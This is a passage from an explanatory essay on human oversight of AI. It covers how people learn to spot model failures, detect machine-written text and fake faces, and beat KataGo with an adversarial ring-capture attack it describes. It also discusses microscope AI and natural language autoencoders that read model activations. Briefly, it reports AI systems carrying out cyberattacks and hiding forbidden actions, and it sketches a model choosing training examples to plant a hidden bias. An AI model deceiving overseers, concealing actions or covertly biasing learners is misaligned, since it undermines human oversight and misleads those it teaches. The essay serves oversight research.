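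Practice helped players much less when Marvin also failed outside the weak type. When Marvin failed on most small circles but never on anything else, the share of players who chose well still rose with practice. It stayed close to half when Marvin failed on 85% of the weak type and 15% of everything else. This may be partly because accepting Marvin's verdict on an ordinary object in that version earned one cent on average, so players who stopped relying on Marvin altogether lost very little. Still, real models tend to err both inside and outside the category that any simple rule picks out, so the second result is the more worrying one.

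A teacher can speed up learning by choosing the examples. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assumed that people judge a new case by the most similar cases they remember. Their program picked the examples that should help such a person most. In their experiment, people answered questions about short passages with a simulated AI that was always right on some topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on others. Fifty people worked through nine examples. After each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting cases, and wrote down a lesson. They then got 15 new questions and, for each, chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing the AI's answer first.

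Half of them wrote accurate lessons. These 25 people averaged 62.8 on a 0-to-100 score for how well their final answers matched the correct ones, while the other 25 averaged 53.5. The lessons may not have caused the whole gap, because careful people may both write better lessons and answer more questions correctly. All 50 together averaged 58.2, about the same as 50 people who had no lessons but could see the AI's answers (57.6).

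Even the people with accurate lessons made poor use of them. Their own notes stayed on the screen, yet they scored only 53.4% when they pressed the button to let the AI answer. Pressing it at random would have scored about 46.7% on average, because the AI was right on seven of the 15 questions. On the questions they answered themselves, they scored 73.9%. The people without lessons scored 57.8% when they used the button. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that they may have pressed it to save effort when they could see that the AI's answer matched their own.

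The program also had no information about what these people were already good at. In simulations, learners with no lessons ended up 17 points short of the best possible accuracy. The gap was 6 points for learners taught by a program that had information about their strengths, and 15 points when the program had no such information and there was some noise in the learning. Better information about the learners might have made the real lessons more useful.

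Describing the model's weakness to people also helps. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports studies in three fields, in which 225 people read descriptions of how a model performs on particular groups of cases. The descriptions helped them correct the model's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate than they were. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a war game in which researchers planted failures in an AI commander. One version stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure the enemy elsewhere and keep using the AI.

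All the weaknesses that people learned in these experiments were easy to state. None of the studies shows a person learning to sense where a classifier fails without being able to put it into words, though few tested for this. What people learn may also stop being reliable when the model changes. Bansal and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that replacing a model with a more accurate one can make people and model together perform worse, because the new model fails in places where people had learned to trust the old one.

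### Recognising a machine's writing

People who work with language models every day seem to learn to recognize their writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked people to sort 300 English non-fiction articles into human-written and machine-written. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the other half under the same headlines. Four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, flagged 57% of the machine-written articles in the first batch, but also about half of the human ones. Five who often used them for writing and editing flagged 93% of the machine-written articles and about 3% of the human ones. Nobody had trained these five for the task or told them which articles they had got wrong.

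The researchers found one excellent detector among their first five recruits, then hired four more people with similar backgrounds, all of whom did well. Experience therefore probably matters, although people who choose to edit text for a living may already have been sensitive to style.

The table gives the share of machine-written articles that each expert recognised in each batch. All the models date from 2024.

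| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Four of the five experts coped well with new models. Expert 3 did not, apparently because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used plenty of both. Without feedback, expert 3 could not find out that this cue had stopped working. Expert 2, who relied heavily on a list of words that ChatGPT overuses, wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written articles as AI-generated in the batch that included Claude's.

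The majority vote misjudged only one of the 300 articles, partly because the experts looked for different things. One noticed that models often name people Emily or Sarah, and another looked for quotations that all sounded alike. In the earlier example of 10,000 questions, a majority of five independent checkers, each 80% accurate, would be right 94% of the time, and 46% of their objections would be correct, compared with 17% for a single checker. Voting helps much less when people share blind spots, and it would add nothing if all five had learned the same mistakes from the same examples.

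These experts could say a good deal about the clues they used. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%, and they complained about lists of exactly three things and vaguely optimistic endings. Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 to write down their clues, and compiled the results into a guidebook. They then told o1-Pro to write articles that would fool a reader using the guidebook. Four of the five experts still recognised at least 87% of these disguised articles (last column).

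So the guidebook may have left out part of the skill. O1-Pro may also have followed the instructions badly, since the experts reported much the same kinds of clue as before, along with new ones, such as how often the disguised articles gave people titles like "Dr." When GPT-4o used the guidebook as a detector, it caught one of the 30 disguised articles. Across all five batches, with step-by-step reasoning, the guidebook raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 42% to 78% and its false alarm rate from 2% to 11%. Sensitivity (d′) rose only from about 1.9 to 2.0, so the guidebook mainly made GPT-4o more likely to label any article machine-written. A better test would have been to give the guidebook to the four people who rarely used language models and see whether they improved.

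### Five minutes with artificial faces

The evidence on faces is less encouraging. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of faces and asked which was not real. One face in each pair was real, and the other was made by StyleGAN3, a program that makes photographs of people who don't exist. Ordinary participants were right 42% of the time. "Super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, were right 54% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

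Other participants first had about five minutes of training, which covered faults such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline and included ten practice faces with feedback. The trained super-recognisers scored 64% and the trained ordinary participants 48%.

The untrained group's score of 42% is worse than guessing. Reversing their answers would make them right 58% of the time, well above the trained group's 48%. Untrained people seem to notice some difference between real and artificial faces but misread it, taking the artificial ones for real. Telling them to distrust that impression might help them more than giving them a list of faults.

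The training helped super-recognisers about as much as it helped everyone else. Gray and colleagues take this as a sign that super-recognisers were already using cues other than the faults covered in the training, because people who had been spotting those faults would have gained less. The experiments didn't identify the other cues, so the skill may be fully tacit.

The skill is fragile, though. In earlier research, untrained super-recognisers did better than chance on faces from StyleGAN2, the previous version of the program. Gray and colleagues haven't yet retested the people they trained, but they cite another training method whose effect lasted at least 20 days. Forgetting may matter less than progress in the generators, since training people to look for bad teeth won't help them when the teeth look right. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*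 reports tests of images made with ChatGPT and DALL·E, and its title states the conclusion.

### Machine-made is not the same as wrong

Someone who can recognise a model's writing can't necessarily tell whether it is true. Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy, and a machine-written article can be entirely correct. If an overseer checks only the model's answers, a perfect detector of machine text would flag them all. *W* and *R* would both be 1, and the flags would not help the overseer find errors.

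Skill at recognizing machine-made work overlaps with skill at finding its mistakes. A third front tooth shows that a face is artificial and is also an error in the picture. An editor who thinks a quotation sounds invented may be right that nobody said it. But she is reacting to style, and a model can produce a false statement in the same style as a true one. Before using such people to find errors, an overseer would need to test them only on machine-written texts, some accurate and some not, and check whether they object more often to the inaccurate ones.

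### How a person beat KataGo

The best example of people exploiting a superhuman model's mistakes comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which many professionals use to analyse their games. This attacker was trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy's network to predict its replies. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although amateurs can beat the attacker.

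A Go player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker places a small group of its own, lets KataGo build a ring of stones around it, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Extra computing time does not reliably prevent this. In five positions that KataGo could still have won, it chose a losing move every time, even after a billion search steps.

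Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then tried the trick without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, and beat it again after giving it nine free stones, a large enough advantage that a professional would expect to beat anyone. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, a different program. The attacker had never trained against Leela Zero and won only 6% of its games against it, so Pelrine seems to have adapted the trick better than the program that found it.

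Most of this skill can be put into words. Wang and colleagues describe the plan in a few sentences, and other players have used it against several programs. A player still needs judgement to tighten the encirclement before the program responds, and the description doesn't supply that judgement.

As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the many people who had played and studied with KataGo since its release in 2019 had exploited this flaw. Professionals had learned a great deal from such programs about how to play, but hardly anything about how the programs fail. Ordinary games rarely contain such rings, so experience was unlikely to reveal the problem, and it was found by a program built to search for flaws. People who know about the flaw can spot the mistake even if they are far weaker players than KataGo.

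The skill has also kept working despite several attempts to fix KataGo. From December 2022, KataGo's developer added positions with such rings to its training, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then retrained the attacker against newer versions. It won 65% of games against the version from December 2023, and another attacker won 56% against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps for each move. A human expert could reproduce the new attacks.

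Tseng and colleagues tried two other defences, putting KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair and building a Go program on a different type of network. New attackers beat both, again by capturing rings. The new rings differ from the old in size and in what lies inside them, but people find them about as easy to deal with. A person who understands "don't let your ring get surrounded" can apply it to all of them, while each retrained program had learned to handle mainly the kinds it had seen. This is probably why the skill lasted here, whereas expert 3's skill at recognising informal writing failed as soon as a model wrote informally.

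### Acting on an objection without reasons

When Pelrine captured KataGo's stones, nobody could dispute that the program had made a mistake. Most overseers won't have such proof, and if their skill is tacit, they can offer only their sense that something is wrong.

Suppose the model is right in 95% of cases and the checker in 80%, and when they disagree, the model is right 83% of the time. A manager who settles each dispute by asking who is more likely to be right will side with the model every time, so the checker will have no effect. She can help only if her objection leads to a further check instead of an immediate verdict. About one in six of her objections is correct, so a further check is worth making if a missed error would cost more than about six times as much as the check. Without her, the error would have to cost more than 20 times as much as the check. The organisation should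 settle this rule in advance and give somebody the authority to hold a case until the check is done. Otherwise a busy manager will probably start dismissing her objections after the first few turn out to be wrong.

The check should rely on something other than the model, preferably ground truth such as a biopsy or a later outcome. If there is none, a reviewer who has not learned from the same model can judge the case without knowing who gave which answer. Another person who learned from the model might only confirm its mistake. If nobody can ever establish the truth, the overseer can rely only on the checker's tested record with similar cases.

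Some decisions need reasons as well as a good track record. Russell and colleagues point out that before accusing a student of plagiarism, someone may want to name the features of the text that seemed suspicious. An accusation backed by reasons can still be wrong. When the experts wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, usually because the writer had used words like "delve" or "crucial". But a student can answer a specific reason like this, which she can't do with "it just reads like a machine". She could show, for instance, that she used the same words in essays written before ChatGPT existed.

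Even the majority vote, which flagged none of the 150 human articles, could still have a false alarm rate of 2% by the 3/n rule. If a university checked 10,000 essays, 500 of them machine-written, that rate would mean 190 false accusations.

Engineers also need to know what is wrong with the model to repair it. A checker who can't tell them can still give them the cases she objected to. Once someone has confirmed which of these are errors, the engineers can look for what they have in common or add them to the training data. KataGo's developer added positions that online players had found, and the program learned to handle them but kept losing to new variants, even though people could describe the weakness. Engineers who had only unexplained errors would have more trouble knowing which variants to test.

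## Is such skill enough to replace deploying the model?

An overseer works alongside a model that keeps running. With microscope AI, people would instead use what the model had learned to do the work themselves, with the model switched off. Skill that they cannot put into words could make this possible if it captures enough of the model's knowledge.

### A microscope instead of an agent

In Hubinger's fuller version of the proposal, people also use tools to inspect the predictive model's internals during training, to check that it only predicts and isn't pursuing a goal. Studying the network should then teach them about the subject as well as about the network. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* quotes Olah's comparison with an astronomer using a telescope, who learns something about lenses but much more about stars.

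The safety argument is that an agent, a system that acts in the world to achieve a goal, has to predict the results of its actions. If its goal differs from its builders' goal, it may find that deceiving them helps. A model that makes predictions without accounting for what people do with them has no such reason to manipulate people. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems have already carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

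A predictor may still pose risks. Hubinger points out that a model able to answer "what is the best action for this person here?" probably has to search for good actions, which is part of what an agent does. Nobody knows whether a clear line separates predicting from goal-seeking. If one does, people would still have to notice a model crossing it before the model became able to hide this from them.

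Another doubt is whether microscope AI can compete with deployed agents. Olah expected agents to outcompete microscopes, but thought the leading developers might stay with microscopes for some time if their tools were very good and their rivals were far behind. Hubinger thinks the answer depends on the work. Microscope AI can't control a robot's fingers, and it doesn't suit decisions too minor to be worth a person's time. It might be enough for running a company or directing research, where a few decisions matter a great deal. A million decisions a day, at a minute each, would fill about 2,080 eight-hour shifts, while twenty a day, at an hour each, would occupy two or three people.

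It is also unclear whether people can understand what a powerful model has learned. Olah expected that a network could be explained completely, though the explanation might be as long as an operating system's code. He thought networks' concepts become clearer as the networks improve, up to about human level, and then become precise but alien. Hubinger suspects that this later loss of clarity only reflects the limits of unaided human readers, and that people with AI help could understand networks beyond that level.

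Cammarata, who coined the term "microscope AI", has recently become more hopeful. When researchers first studied the image network InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, make 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. But someone who knows what each neuron responds to may still not know how the neurons produce an answer together. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later, and Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult.

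### With the model switched off

Teaching from examples looks attractive because it doesn't need a complete account of anything. The learner practises until she can do the task, and then the model can go back in storage, where it can't act. She has her own goals and common sense, and her employer can license, supervise and dismiss her, as employers have always done with skilled people who can't explain how they do their work. Hatcheries relied on such people to sort chicks for decades, and Go professionals study with a program at home and then play without it. This arrangement could work well for one important judgement that a person can make in a minute.

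However, a learner who practises on a model's labels relies entirely on its output, so this is not quite the microscope that Olah had in mind, which involves looking inside the model. If the model's answers were misleading, a person looking inside might see why, but the learner would just learn the misleading answers. The researchers in the AlphaZero study combined the two approaches by looking inside the network to choose the puzzles and giving the grandmasters its own moves as solutions.

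Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), which includes the chess work, divides knowledge extraction into four stages: deciding what an explanation has to provide, locating the concept in the network, verifying that it influences the network's behaviour, and translating it into a form that people can use. Examples can serve as the translation, but they can't show that the network uses the concept. Without verification, a learner could master a pattern that the network stores but doesn't use.

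### What the trained person can't replace

People usually acquire only part of the model's ability. In the less successful of the two retinal studies, they gained about an eighth of the network's advantage over chance. In the other, they roughly matched the network, but that network was weak. Their advantage over chance was about a third of that of the best network trained on far more photographs, though this comparison involves different photographs. A hospital with results like these would be under pressure to resume using the model.

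A doctor also works more slowly than a network. The hospital can install a second copy of the network in minutes, but a second doctor needs her own training. Doctors eventually retire, and when a better model comes out, they all have to learn again.

The skills in these studies are also narrow. Suppose a job requires ten judgements, all of which must be right, and a trained person matches the model on 90% of cases for each. If her errors are independent, she will match it on the whole job only 35% of the time. The rate is often higher in real jobs, because people notice mistakes and correct them. But someone replacing a general-purpose language model would need thousands of such skills, and no study has taught people more than a handful.

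This narrowness weakens the safety case too. A network that sorts retinal photographs doesn't make plans or act on the world, so switching it off removes little of the danger that microscope AI is meant to avoid. The worrying systems carry out long and varied work on their own, and nobody has shown that people can learn such work from a set of examples. Tacit skill therefore seems most able to replace the models that pose the least danger. The main exception would be a powerful general model that people never deploy, but use under close control to teach one valuable judgement, such as recognising a disease that doctors can't yet detect.

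Finally, a learner may pick up habits that nobody has examined. For example, a network might rely on the rim that a particular camera leaves on its images, and two hundred doctors might learn this habit from it. A hospital that discovers the problem can withdraw the network the same day, but it can't remove the habit from the doctors, some of whom will have trained others by then.

### Lessons that the model picks

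There is an argument, but no direct evidence, that a model choosing its own teaching examples could pass on something its learners would reject if anyone stated it.

A hypothetical bank has records of 10,000 past loans. Half the borrowers live in the north of the town and half in the south, and 10% of each group failed to repay. To train new staff, a model picks 20 unpaid loans, 18 of them from the north, and 20 repaid loans, 18 of them from the south. Every label is true, but a trainee who comes to distrust northern applications will get 36 of the 40 right, although living in the north has nothing to do with repayment. She would probably object if someone told her to turn down northerners, but if the address is one of thirty details in each file, she may notice only that some applications feel wrong.

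The model can shape a lesson by choosing which cases to show, and an auditor who checked only the labels would find nothing wrong. Choosing cases also gives the model more room to shape the lesson than labelling them does. Fifty yes-or-no labels can carry at most 50 bits of information, where each bit halves the number of possibilities, while the choice of 50 cases out of 100,000 can carry about 616 bits. People would not absorb anything like all of this, but a small practice set is not much protection in itself.

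In the studies of human learners described so far, people or fixed programs picked the examples, and no model was trying to instil anything. The closest result is "subliminal learning" between language models, which *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes. Researchers prompt one model to prefer a certain animal, then train another on the first one's preferences among numbers, and the second model acquires the preference for the animal. People learn very differently from language models, so this may not carry over to them. In the tissue experiments, people did adopt an adviser's consistent errors, but there the advice itself was wrong.

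Researchers could test the argument by giving two groups the same number of correctly labelled cases, with one group's cases chosen at random and the other's chosen by a model instructed to create a particular bias. In the meantime, trainers can compare the chosen examples with the archive. At the bank, counting addresses would reveal the problem, but someone has to think of doing it. Trainers could instead draw the practice cases at random within each label, which would remove the model's influence over the choice, but learners would lose the benefit of well-chosen examples.

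### If the best abilities can't become rules

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* offers a proof by contradiction that bears on whether people can put a model's best knowledge into words. If people could fully explain a language model, they would have a set of readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input. These rules would be equivalent to an expert system, but expert systems are weaker than language models. The paper concludes that no such set of rules exists, and that the abilities that make language models better than expert systems must be the ones that rules can't capture.

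The proof uses "expert system" in two senses. The equivalence requires the term to cover every possible set of readable rules, but the historical evidence covers only the sets that engineers wrote. The conclusion also goes further than the premises support, because even if no set of rules captured everything a model does, the missing part might not be the valuable part.

The paper's second argument is that the parts of a real skill depend on one another. Its example is an ancient Chinese story about a cook who carves an ox with perfect ease. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard the cook pressed a moment ago. Separate if-then rules handle this badly, but scientists use equations for this kind of mutual dependence, as when they calculate the paths of planets that pull on each other.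 The paper is also inconsistent, because it grants that a thick enough manual could in theory describe the cook's skill but concludes that such knowledge is impossible to write down even in principle.

There is also evidence against the strong version of the claim. In Spangher and colleagues' study, checks and stated criteria accounted for most of what was predictable in preferences about programming. People value good programming, so it seems that at least some valuable ability can be described. A weaker, more plausible claim is that every description will leave something out, and that the amount varies from task to task.

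If the strong claim were right, teaching from examples would be the only way left to pass on a model's best abilities. The paper describes apprenticeship this way, as long practice followed by sudden insight. It also gives an example of comparing shapes without defining them. No geometric term exactly fits a watermelon, but anyone can see that its shape is closer to a cantaloupe's than to a banana's. A learner can absorb many such comparisons without any rules.

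But even the only remaining route may not be a good one. According to the paper, the valuable abilities come from billions of numbers that all affect one another, and a person who studies a few hundred cases will probably acquire only a small part of those abilities. She also couldn't explain what she had learned to the people who have to act on it. So the ambitious form of microscope AI, in which people understand what the model has learned and decide accordingly, would fail for the abilities that matter most. A modest form would still work, in which people make certain judgements better because a model once taught them.

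The paper recommends using language models, with strict limits on what they can access, rather than replacing them with people. It compares this to nuclear security, which doesn't depend on the guards' good character. It also describes partial explanations as valuable because they can narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

### New words for machine concepts

Researchers have tried three ways of putting a model's knowledge into words. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people and machines have different concepts, so our existing vocabulary is not enough for understanding AI, and they proposed inventing new words. To demonstrate this, they added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained the numbers that represent it. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. People already had both of these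 ideas and wanted the model to follow them. It is harder to name an idea that only the model has so that people can learn it.

A name lets people refer to what they have learned, which they can't do with skill alone. If the idea behind AlphaZero's detour with the bishop had a name, coaches could collect more examples of it and argue over doubtful ones. People could also use a name when asking a language model for more of a quality or for an explanation that avoids it.

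But an invented word has no definition for people to look up, so they understand it only through the skill they learn from examples. Researchers can also use that skill to test the word. They could train two people separately on examples, then show them a mix of new answers that the model wrote with and without the word in its instructions. If both people can pick out the answers written with the word, they have learned to recognize an effect that the word reliably has on the model's answers. If they can do so for recipes but not for legal advice, the word means something narrower than its inventors thought.

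### Models that teach in conversation

Also in 2025, Been Kim and colleagues proposed that language models should teach people through conversation. The model would work out what the learner already knows and adapt its explanations to her, and researchers would judge the model by how well she came to understand. She could also ask questions, which a set of examples doesn't allow. A grandmaster could ask why the bishop shouldn't go straight to e3, or what change in the position would make that the better move.

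The proposal depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation is less complete, and less suited to high-stakes work when the model might be deceptive. They also expect it to be hard to evaluate, because the learner's replies shape the lesson. Even an honest model may leave out a lot. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning may be a poorer guide to how it reached an answer.

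Someone who learned the skill from the conversation is poorly suited to check what the model said in it. A better checker would be someone who learned the same task from examples labelled with the true answers and never saw the explanation. Suppose the model says it judges photographs by the width of a blood vessel. Researchers could give that rule to untrained people, have the checker judge the same photographs by eye, and look up the true answer wherever they disagree. If the checker is usually right in those cases, the explanation omits something she can see. If the people using the rule are usually right, the explanation contains something she didn't learn from the examples.

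### Turning activations into text

The most developed of these methods doesn't rely on what the model chooses to tell people. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two extra copies of a language model. One copy receives a set of activations from the original and writes a description of them. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards descriptions that make a close rebuild possible, and the researchers measure success as

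share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuild) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activations).

A score of 1 is a perfect rebuild, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. Their systems score between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one example, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before it wrote the second line, the description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. About half the time, Claude then ended the line with a word that fitted the change, usually "mouse" or "house". So the descriptions can capture something that affects the model's behavior.

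The descriptions can also point to a cause, which a trained observer often can't. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. An experienced user could have flagged those answers as odd. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more systematic test, in which an AI auditor had to discover a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% with other tools.

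However, many of the statements in the descriptions are false, and some quote phrases that don't appear in the text the model was reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that a good rebuild doesn't guarantee true statements. Before the main training, both copies practise on descriptions written by Claude. The researchers used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to train one system in the normal way and another that started from descriptions Claude had deliberately made false.

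| Model whose activations were described | Share recovered | Statements that were true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 64% about themes, 28% about named things, 24% about details |
| Qwen2.5-7B, normal start | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, false start | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Starting from false descriptions hardly affected the reconstruction. Similarly, two card players can use "clubs" to mean a strong hand, as long as the partner understands the code. A simpler reason may be that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A system trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which covers that word, still recovered 0.67. The Qwen experiments used a small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, so they may exaggerate the problem for larger models. Training also made the normal system less truthful, and the share of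 its statements that were true fell from 21% to 7.6%.

Lindsey reports that, as of December 2026, Anthropic's monitors already use tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic thinks the approach is proving workable but is not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It advises reading the descriptions for their general themes and confirming anything important by another method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

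Training readers might help. Researchers could show people thousands of statements about texts, tell them which were true, and test whether they learned to sense which new ones to believe. If a trained reader accepted 80% of the true statements and 20% of the false ones, 56% of the statements she accepted about details would be true, compared with 24% of all the statements about details. For themes, the share would rise from 64% to 88%.

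That training would use statements that anyone can check against the text. The statements that matter most for safety are about what the model is planning or suspects, and false statements of that kind may show different signs. To train and test readers on them, researchers would need models in which they had implanted hidden motives, as in the auditing test. Even then, a reader who did well on implanted motives might do worse on ones that arose by accident.
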